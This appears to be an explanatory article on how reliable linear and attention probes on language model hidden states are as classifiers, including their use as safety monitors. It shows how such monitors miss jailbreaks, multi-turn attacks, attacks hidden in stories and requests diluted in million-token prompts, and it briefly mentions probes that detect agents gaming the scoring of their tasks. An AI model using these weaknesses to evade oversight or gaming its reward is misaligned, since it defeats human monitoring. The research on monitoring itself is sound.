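# How reliable are linear and small neural probes on language model hidden states as text classifiers?

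## What a probe is and what it means for one to be reliable

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property might be whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, or whether a patient's message to a clinic is urgent. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged and only fits some extra weights, often a few thousand, on labeled texts. Researchers began building probes about a decade ago to study what neural networks represent, and AI companies now also run them as filters on live traffic. A probe can do almost perfectly on the texts its builders held back for testing and still fail badly on other texts.

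### From text to hidden states

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens can be whole words or pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. For example, "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". For each token in its vocabulary, the model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. A text therefore enters the model as a sequence of vectors, one per token.

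A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, a small neural network, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations. Without the rescaling steps, the update for one token at layer l comes down to two lines:

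m = h(l − 1) + attention output

h(l) = m + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state at layer l, also called its activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for each vocabulary entry, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Information that one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also point out that individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything on their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is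 therefore little reason to expect a single "harmfulness coordinate" to look up, and a probe has to combine many coordinates.

Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a message of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states and about 13 million numbers. Attention only reaches backwards, so only the last token's hidden state can carry information about the entire message. Whoever builds a probe must choose a layer, which tokens to use, and a pooling rule to turn many tokens into one vector or score.

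### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

In this formula, h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds values of w and b that give high p to texts with the label and low p to texts without it.

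Take a clinic that wants to pick out urgent messages from patients, and pretend that its language model has hidden states of only three numbers. For one message h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The trained probe has w = (0.8, 0.3, −1.0) and b = −0.2. Then

w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.6

and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe flags the message as urgent. For Llama-3.1-8B the calculation is the same with 4,096 weights and one constant.

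The probe responds only to movement along one direction, w. If the hidden state above changes to (3.0, −1.0, 1.3), the score stays at exactly 0.6, because the first coordinate adds 0.8 to the score and the third takes 0.8 away. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that changes at right angles to w have no effect on the score of real probes either. An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, so it can pick up patterns that no single direction captures.

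It is safer to treat p as a score until someone has checked it against outcomes. A p of 0.65 can sometimes be read as a 65% chance that the message is urgent, but the probes in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, built to spot conversations where a lot is at stake, consistently gave figures that were too low when compared with the labels.

### From measuring instrument to working classifier

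The method grew out of attempts to understand networks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review, traces it to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did something similar with the hidden states of a translation network. At about the same time, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the idea to image recognition and called the classifiers "probes". Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers and compared them to thermometers placed at different spots. Training a probe never alters the network under study.

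In ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the picture. Alain and Bengio argue that the information instead becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on the form in which a layer holds information as well as on whether the layer holds it at all, and a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. A probe's success also does not prove that the network uses what the probe found, which Belinkov counts among the method's main limitations.

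That last gap may not matter much to someone who just wants a good filter. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes a conventional classifier, which should perform well on real-world data, from a probe in the original sense, which should measure how easily one can decode a property from a representation. Companies that filter traffic with probes now use them as conventional classifiers.

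By 2023, researchers had begun using probes as classifiers. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that year on a language model's hidden states to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes failed even on simple negated statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both results and gives the critique as its reason for prioritizing performance on unfamiliar data. Developers have adopted probes despite such doubts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings contributed to the probes that now protect Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange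 and passes suspicious ones to stronger classifiers. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that monitor AI agents for gaming the scoring of their tasks.

Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra computation. A separate language model that checks each message has to process the text from scratch. A probe reuses hidden states that the main model has already computed, and adds little more than one multiplication per coordinate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a linear probe adds about 0.1% to the main model's computation, and their larger dedicated classifier adds 25%. The probe figure is only illustrative, since the real one depends on confidential details of the model. Their better probes detected dangerous requests about as well as a dedicated classifier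 2% of the main model's size, but less well than the larger one. Kramár and colleagues report a more favourable trade-off, in which their best probes performed comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

These savings apply only when the text already passes through the language model for some other reason. If a clinic runs an 8-billion-parameter model solely to feed a probe, each classification requires the compute of the whole model. The clinic also needs access to the hidden states, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

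### AUROC, recall and false positive rate

Suppose the clinic's probe scores eight messages, four of them urgent.

| Message | Urgent? | Score p |
|---|---|---|
| My father collapsed and isn't answering | yes | 0.44 |
| Bad chest pain since this morning | yes | 0.38 |
| My daughter swallowed bleach | yes | 0.31 |
| I can't feel my left arm | yes | 0.27 |
| My prescription runs out on Friday | no | 0.21 |
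| Can I move my appointment to Tuesday? | no | 0.15 |
| Do you take my insurance? | no | 0.09 |
| Where do I park? | no | 0.04 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Four urgent and four routine messages make 16 pairs, and the urgent message scores higher in all of them, so the AUROC is 1, a perfect ranking. If the prescription message had scored 0.35, it would have outranked two urgent ones, and the AUROC would be 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

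To act on the scores, the clinic needs a threshold. Recall is the share of positives above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives above it. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probe flags nothing, even though it ranks every positive above every negative. Recall is 0, and a man with chest pain waits in the ordinary queue. At 0.25, recall is 4/4 and the false positive rate is 0/4. At 0.1, recall is still 4/4, but two of the four routine messages are also flagged, so the false positive rate is 2/4. The AUROC is 1 at all three thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores.

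The same problem occurs with real probes. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that use alarming words in both harmless requests (killing a Python process) and harmful ones (killing a person). A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench, depending on the language model. This was partly because the probes ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, where AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. But the toxic prompts in OR-Bench also got lower scores overall, so more of them fell below the fixed threshold.

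A second problem with AUROC is that it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A service with a million harmless requests a day and a false positive rate of 1% raises 10,000 false alarms daily, so its operators care mostly about performance at false positive rates well below 1%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that gives more weight to low false positive rates.

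### Three meanings of "reliable"

A probe can be reliable in three senses. It can predict the labels on a same-source test, which uses held-out texts from the datasets that supplied its training texts. It can predict the labels on a new-source test, which uses texts from datasets that were not used in training. And it can detect the property that the label names, such as urgency, rather than a spurious feature, which is a different feature that happens to accompany that property in the data.

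A probe can score well on held-out test data and still fail on new messages, as an invented example shows. A clinic collects 1,000 urgent messages, all transcripts of calls to its emergency line, and 1,000 routine ones, all from the booking form on its website. It trains a probe on 1,600 of these 2,000 messages and tests it on the other 400, where the AUROC is 0.99. The clinic then launches an app in which patients type all their messages, urgent or not, and the AUROC on those is 0.56, barely above chance. To find out why, a nurse makes up a few messages. The probe gives a high score to "Um, hi, yeah, I wanted to move my appointment" and a low one to "Severe chest pain since 7 a.m." It separates transcribed speech from typed text, a difference that matched the labels exactly in the original 2,000 messages.

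No statistic computed on those 400 held-out messages could have revealed the problem, because a speech detector and an urgency detector would label all of them identically. The new-source test revealed it only because speech no longer predicted urgency in the app's messages. If the clinic had instead tested the probe on messages from a second clinic with the same phone line and the same kind of booking form, the AUROC might well have been 0.99 again. Labels can also fail to capture the property the probe is meant to detect. If the staff who labelled the messages tended to overlook strokes, a probe that reproduced their labels perfectly would overlook strokes as well.

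Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar pattern in probes for malicious requests. Across seven language models, accuracy on same-source tests was above 98%, but the probes caught only between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts in two collections from other sources. Those are recall figures at a fixed threshold, so a better threshold might have recovered some of the loss. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which they replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learnt typical phrasings and trigger words.

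Tsatsos's results suggest that probes can draw on more than vocabulary. On XSTest, where vocabulary alone is a poor guide, the best classifier using the text's characters and words reached an AUROC of 0.73, well below the probes. But at their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

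## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the pooling rule

A probe for the clinic's messages could read any of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. Within a layer, it could read one token's hidden state or use a pooling rule to combine information from all the message's tokens. These choices often matter little on short messages, but on very long texts, changing only the pooling rule can make the difference between catching nearly every attack and catching almost none.

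### The layer

Builders usually choose the layer with a sweep, in which they fit one probe per layer, score each on held-out labelled texts, and keep the layer that did best. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a sweep over the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B found that accuracy peaked at layer 30 and declined slowly after that.

Layers near the middle are a common choice. Kramár and colleagues read the layer halfway up their model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, got their most reliable results from layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on language and vision models, reading from eight points within each layer. For language models, it worked well to always read the rescaled copy of the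 residual stream that enters the feed-forward block 60% of the way up the model. On average, this gave 86% of the accuracy gain over the final layer's output that picking the best location for each dataset would have given. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is the 19th layer.

In Alain and Bengio's image network, by contrast, probes kept improving almost up to the last layer. Odonnat and colleagues point out that developers train such networks for a single classification task, so the last layer may well be the best one for that task. A language model's last layers prepare the next-token prediction, and a label such as urgency may be easier to read from earlier layers.

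A late layer can work as well as a middle one. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that predict how many tokens of an answer remain. In the small model Qwen3-4B, their error fell through the middle third of the layers and then stayed level. A probe that read all the layers together beat every single-layer probe, but Kramár and colleagues note that storage and loading time grow with the number of layers used.

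Choosing the best layer from a sweep also makes a probe look slightly better than it is, because part of that layer's lead comes from luck on the texts used to compare layers. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher at the peak layer than at a layer chosen on separate data. Odonnat and colleagues picked each location by its test accuracy, so the best-location gains they report are upper bounds. A builder can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting results on another.

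### One token or all of them

Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text, but it may not keep everything the text contained. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), earlier context reaches each hidden state compressed and filtered, so pooling can recover information that no single position retains. For example, if a patient mentions chest pain in the first line and ends with "thanks, and happy new year", the pain may matter little for predicting the next word, so the last hidden state may not retain it.

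Chat software wraps each message in special tokens, and the one that closes the user's turn is a better place to probe. At that token, the model has processed the whole request and is about to produce a reply that depends on it. Smith and colleagues trained probes for harmful intent on prompts that included jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best, but reading only the closing token did about as well. They suggest that the model naturally gathers information about the harmful content there.

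The last token did much worse in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, where last-token probes consistently trailed probes that used every token. The paper attributes this to the label often depending on context from the entire conversation. A builder therefore can't assume that the last token summarizes the text well enough, and comparing it with a pooled probe takes little extra work.

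### The pooling rules

Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the scores that a linear probe gives to the n tokens of a text, so that sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b. A pooling rule turns these into one score. The last column of the table shows an example for a four-token text with scores −1, 3, 1 and −1.

| Rule | Score for the whole text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.5 |
| Last token | sₙ | −1 |
| Maximum | largest sⱼ | 3 |
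| Moving average | largest eⱼ, where eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·eⱼ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | 1.25 (α = 0.5) |
| Rolling window | largest mean of T neighbouring scores | 2 (T = 2) |
| Attention | a₁·s₁ + … + aₙ·sₙ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)) | 2.04 |
| Rolling attention | largest value, over windows of T tokens, of (sum of aⱼ·sⱼ) / (sum of aⱼ) | 2.76 (T = 2) |

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the hidden states and scoring the average. The order of pooling and scoring does matter when you take the maximum instead. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes how some builders take the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate across tokens and train the probe on the resulting vector. That vector can combine coordinates from many tokens without matching the hidden state of any one of them.

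The attention probe learns two lists of weights. One, usually written v, scores each token, as w does. The other, q, determines how much each token's score counts. In the example, q·h is 2 for the second token and 0 for the others, so the second token gets 71% of the total weight. If every entry of q is zero, all tokens count equally and the rule becomes the mean. An attention probe can also have several heads, each with its own q and v, and it adds up their results.

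Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can run while text arrives, keeping just two numbers per head: the running weighted average and the logarithm of the running total weight. It does not need to compare every token with every other, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Results on texts of ordinary length

No pooling rule is best for every task. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, compared mean, last-token and attention probes on two small Gemma models. On one collection of datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic and recognising jailbreaks, mean probes generally beat last-token probes. On a second collection, taken from earlier work on individual neurons, last-token probes generally beat mean probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly outperformed mean probes on the first collection, while those with one head gave mixed results.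 On the second collection, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. An attention probe can reproduce last-token pooling if it weights late positions strongly enough, but training may not find those weights.

The differences between pooling rules are often small. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, only slightly ahead of the mean. On the test data, a variant that weights tokens by their own scores slightly outperformed attention. Maximum-based probes nearly caught up on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because specific words decided the label there. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token did best on the environmental task, and the maximum did best on the social and governance tasks.

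Kramár and colleagues found a larger benefit on twelve public datasets, training and testing within each one. Attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression results from earlier work. Their attention probes also contained a small neural network, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that attention probes removed most of the advantage that pooling had given to probes built on sparse autoencoder features.

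*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a single-head attention probe consistently had a lower AUROC than a matched linear probe with mean pooling, often by a wide margin, across six monitored models and two datasets. One suggested reason is that the attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to classify them. If one class is rare in the training data, the probe has few examples from which to learn the right tokens. Both probes took each token's distances to 600 reference points as input instead of its raw hidden state, so the result may not apply to ordinary probes.

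Changing the pooling rule after training can also reduce a probe's performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that AUROC fell in every case when directions fitted to last-token hidden states were applied to every token and the maximum was used as the final score. Hidden states in the middle of a text can differ in mean and spread from those at the end, so a direction that separates the classes at the end may not do so elsewhere. The experiment does not show how well the maximum would work with a direction fitted on all tokens.

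### Dilution and false alarms

Long texts expose weaknesses that short ones hide. Suppose that a document of 100,000 tokens contains a request for help with a cyberattack. The 50 tokens of the request score +4 each, and the other 99,950 score −0.5. The mean is then

(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 0.5) / 100,000 = −49,775 / 100,000 ≈ −0.498

If all 100,000 tokens were harmless, the mean would be −0.5. The request raises it by about 0.002, too little to stand out from ordinary variation between documents. The maximum is +4, the same as for the request alone. In a 100-token message where the request makes up half the tokens, the mean would be clearly positive, at +1.75, so a builder who tests only short messages will not notice that averaging hides the request in long ones.

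Attention reduces the dilution but doesn't remove it. If q·h is 3 for the request tokens and 0 for the rest, each request token gets about 20 times the weight of any other token. In the 100-token message, the request gets 95% of the weight and the score is about +3.8. In the long document, the request gets only 1%, because the small weights of the other 99,950 tokens add up, and the score is about −0.46. The request tokens would need a q·h of about 7.6 to get half the weight there, and training on short texts does little to produce such a high value.

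The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose that one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident. If these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a single token above the threshold is enough to flag a text, and each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with a million. To flag only 1% of the million-token texts, the rate per token would have to fall to about one in 100 million. Neighbouring tokens share context, so real false alarms tend to cluster, and the true figure would probably be lower than 63%, though it would still rise with length.

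Averaging token scores over a rolling window is a compromise between averaging over the whole text and taking the highest token score. With a ten-token window, one token at +4 among nine at −0.5 gives a window score of −0.05, while a harmful request of 50 tokens, each at +4, fills whole windows and still scores +4. The window filters out isolated errors but doesn't prevent false positives when a harmless passage raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens.

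### Cyberattack requests in million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules in probes that detect cyberattack requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 3,175 training texts included short attacks, short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns, but no long prompts.

The nine test sets all differed from the training data. Four held harmless text: short coding prompts, short security questions that resemble attacks, long coding prompts, and conversations about security. The other five held attacks: short ones, long ones, attacks that emerge over several turns, attacks combined with known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden inside stories. To make the long prompts, the team surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the team placed the malicious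 request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they were based on requests that also appeared in the training data, which left 436.

Several of the probes pass each hidden state through a small neural network before pooling. The MultiMax probe takes the maximum for each head and adds the results. The rolling attention probe has ten heads and windows of ten tokens. The table gives error rates in percent for six of the probes.

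| Test set | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | MultiMax, 20 heads | Rolling attention | Attention, trained on long texts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Long coding prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
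| Security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Attacks hidden in stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 35.5 |
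| **Weighted error** | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 38.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

False alarms on everyday traffic count most heavily in the weighted error, and the team set each probe's threshold to minimise a similar measure on validation data.

The two linear probes make the clearest comparison because both are trained with mean pooling and differ only in the pooling rule used after training. With the mean, the probe missed 99% of long attacks. With the largest moving average, it missed 2%, but it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long prompts, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues say that attention probes flag too much on long prompts, which does not fit these figures.

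Three maximum-based probes missed no long attacks, but they flagged very different shares of harmless long prompts: 82% for the 20-head MultiMax probe, 44% for an attention probe switched to maxima after training, and 6.5% for a 20-head rolling attention probe also switched to maxima. The false alarm rate therefore doesn't depend on the pooling rule alone. It also depends partly on the threshold, which the team chose using validation data without long prompts. The largest of a million scores tends to be higher than the largest of a thousand, so a threshold chosen on shorter prompts can be too low for long ones. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight when setting thresholds. With those thresholds, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged 23% of harmless long prompts and missed 0.9% of long attacks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed every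 long attack.

Among the methods trained only on short texts, rolling attention came closest to solving the problem. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But it missed 42% of the attacks hidden in stories, and it flagged more of the harmless security conversations than plain attention did.

Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the share of long attacks that a plain attention probe missed to 1.3%, while it flagged the same share of harmless long prompts, 1.2%. Training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the hidden states for so many tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and software has to keep moving them in and out. The probe's overall error was 2.4%, against 2.6% for rolling attention, which is a small improvement for the added cost. A developer who trains one probe a year might still pay it, but one who wants to try hundreds of designs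 probably would not.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design, which takes both the largest and the smallest values across tokens, reached a weighted error of 2.5%. But AlphaEvolve's feedback included the probes' errors on some long prompts, so this design had an advantage over probes developed using only short texts.

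The trained probe also depends on the seed, which sets the random weights that training starts from. The team trained each architecture from 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median architecture. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by 3.9 points, about 13 times as much. Some maximum-based probes varied far more between seeds. One had a test error of 7.6% at its median seed, 4.5% at the seed the team chose and 2.2% at its best seed. Even after the team allowed for this variation, rolling attention was reliably better than plain attention, but the small difference between rolling attention and the AlphaEvolve design could easily have been due to chance.

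The linear probes in the table may also have been poorly trained. On the twelve public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. If the same settings held back the linear probes in the table, some of their errors on short texts come from poor fitting, but better fitting would not remove the dilution in long texts.

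### Pooling or nonlinearity?

The widest gap between an attention probe and a linear one comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict a model's final answer from only the first part of the reasoning it writes before answering. The model was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and the task was exam questions with four possible answers. On 528 held-out questions, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the attention probe was right 88% of the time and the linear probe 32%. Guessing would give about 25%.

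Most of the 56-point gap probably reflects the attention probe's access to more tokens, rather than a final answer present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The linear probe received only one token's hidden state at a time, while the attention probe could use every token up to that point. The attention probe had no hidden layer either. It scored each token with a weighted sum, and its only nonlinear step was calculating the token weights. Boppana and colleagues do not report a linear probe with mean pooling, which would have shown how much of the gain required learned token weights.

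Tuning may also account for some of the gap. Both probes used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, chosen to suit the attention probe. The attention probe was sensitive to this choice. At a hundredth of the chosen rate, its accuracy was 26%, no better than guessing. A linear probe with its own settings might have done better than 32%.

As a check, Boppana and colleagues trained the same attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%. This makes it unlikely that an error in the evaluation would let any probe score well. They take the result as evidence that the probe reads out an answer already present in the hidden states instead of working it out. But a probe that worked out the answers itself would also fail this check, because no classifier could learn to predict the model's real answers from random labels.

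The Gemini results separate the two explanations better. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of long attacks. The plain attention probe, which adds a small neural network followed by learned token weights, missed 88%. The moving-average probe has neither addition and missed 2%.

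## Fitting a linear probe

Once a builder has chosen a layer and a pooling rule, each text is a single vector with a label, and fitting a linear probe is an ordinary statistics problem. But there are often only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, each with several thousand numbers. With so many numbers per text, a huge range of weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly, and many of them are useless on new text. Fitting methods differ mainly in which weight vector they pick.

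### Logistic regression step by step

The builder runs the labelled texts through the language model, saves one vector per text and sets some texts aside for the final test. The builder then standardises each coordinate of every vector by subtracting that coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the training texts.

Raw coordinates have very different scales, and a few large ones can dominate the rest. Tsatsos compared the same direction in a base model and its successor, and found that the cosine similarity in raw coordinates (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the training prompts. Scales also differ between models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance of a coordinate within one class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The same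 penalty on large weights would be severe in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

Hidden states from new texts must be standardized with the means and standard deviations of the training set, so the builder saves those values with the probe. Dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and adjusting the constant gives an equivalent probe for raw hidden states.

Training then looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

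J(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + ‖w‖² / (2C)

where xᵢ is the standardised vector of text i, yᵢ is 1 or 0, and pᵢ = sigmoid(w·xᵢ + b). The first part is the cross-entropy. A message with p = 0.65 adds 0.43 to it if the message is urgent and 1.05 if it is routine, while a routine message with p = 0.99 adds 4.6. The second part is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights divided by 2C. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. Because the cross-entropy is a sum over texts, the same C also penalises less, relative to the data, as the training set grows.

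Suppose the training set is two texts with one coordinate each, an urgent text at x = 1 and a routine one at x = −1. Any positive w classifies both correctly, and without a penalty a larger w always lowers the loss, so the weight grows without limit and p approaches 1 for the urgent text and 0 for the routine one. With C = 100, the best weight is 3.9 and the urgent text gets p = 0.98. With C = 1, the best weight is 0.67 and the urgent text gets p = 0.66.

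In thousands of dimensions, the penalty also changes the direction of w. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

w = C · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

so the weight vector is a sum of the training vectors, each multiplied by the probe's error on that text. Under a very strong penalty, w is tiny, and every pᵢ is close to the overall share of positives. The sum is then proportional to the mean of the positive texts minus the mean of the negative ones. Under a very weak penalty, if some hyperplane separates the classes, w approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between them. The choice of C therefore moves the probe between these two extremes.

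Cross-validation is the usual way to choose C. The builder splits the training texts into, say, five parts, trains on four with each candidate C, scores the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been scored once. The builder then picks the C with the highest average AUROC, refits the probe on all the training texts, and scores the test set once. In each round of cross-validation, the builder should recompute the means and standard deviations from the four parts used for training. Closely related texts should also stay in the same part. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct medical answers and kept the right and wrong answer to each question on the same side of the split.

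Fitting a linear probe takes little compute once the hidden states exist. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, cross-validated a probe at every layer of a model with about 7 billion parameters. For 5,000 texts, this took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Why training accuracy means almost nothing

Thomas Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of ways in which a linear classifier with a constant can split N points in d dimensions into two labelled groups:

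2 · [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

The points must be in general position, so in a plane, for example, no three can lie on one line. For the four corners of a square, N = 4 and d = 2, so the count is 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and a straight line cannot produce the two in which opposite corners get the same label and adjacent corners get different labels.

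Hidden states in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 coordinates. With 1,024 training texts, N − 1 is 1,023, so the sum includes every nonzero binomial coefficient and equals 2¹⁰²³. Doubling it gives 2¹⁰²⁴, the number of possible labellings. Counting equations gives the same result. To give each text an arbitrary score, the probe must satisfy 1,024 linear equations, and it has 3,585 adjustable parameters.

A probe could therefore reach 100% training accuracy on these texts even if their labels were random. A linear probe can fit every labelling of up to 3,585 texts, exactly half the labellings of 7,170, and fewer than one in 10,000 of the labellings of 7,500. Two identical texts with different labels break the general position condition, and a strong penalty can keep training accuracy below 100%, but training accuracy is still uninformative in both cases. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on 800 texts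 with shuffled labels, using hidden states with more than 2,000 coordinates, and the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.49 on held-out texts.

### Why the probe can still work on new text

Tsatsos trained probes on fewer than 450 prompts with at least 3,584 coordinates each, so a linear probe could separate any labelling of them. The probes still had high AUROCs on XSTest prompts of types absent from their training data. The fitting method must therefore have picked a direction that generalized from among the many that fit the training data equally well.

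Hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others, and an L2 penalty discourages the probe from relying on the low-variance ones. To spread the scores by one unit along a direction with standard deviation 10, the probe needs a weight of 0.1. Along a direction with standard deviation 0.01, it needs a weight of 100, and the penalty is a million times larger. Memorising arbitrary labels usually requires large weights on many low-variance directions, so the penalty discourages that too.

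Ridge regression, which uses the same penalty with squared error instead of cross-entropy, has an exact formula for this. Its weight along a principal direction with variance v is the unpenalised weight multiplied by

v / (v + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of texts. If λ/n is 1, a direction with variance 50 keeps 98% of its weight and one with variance 0.05 keeps 5%. The probe behaves as if it had far fewer than 3,584 adjustable numbers.

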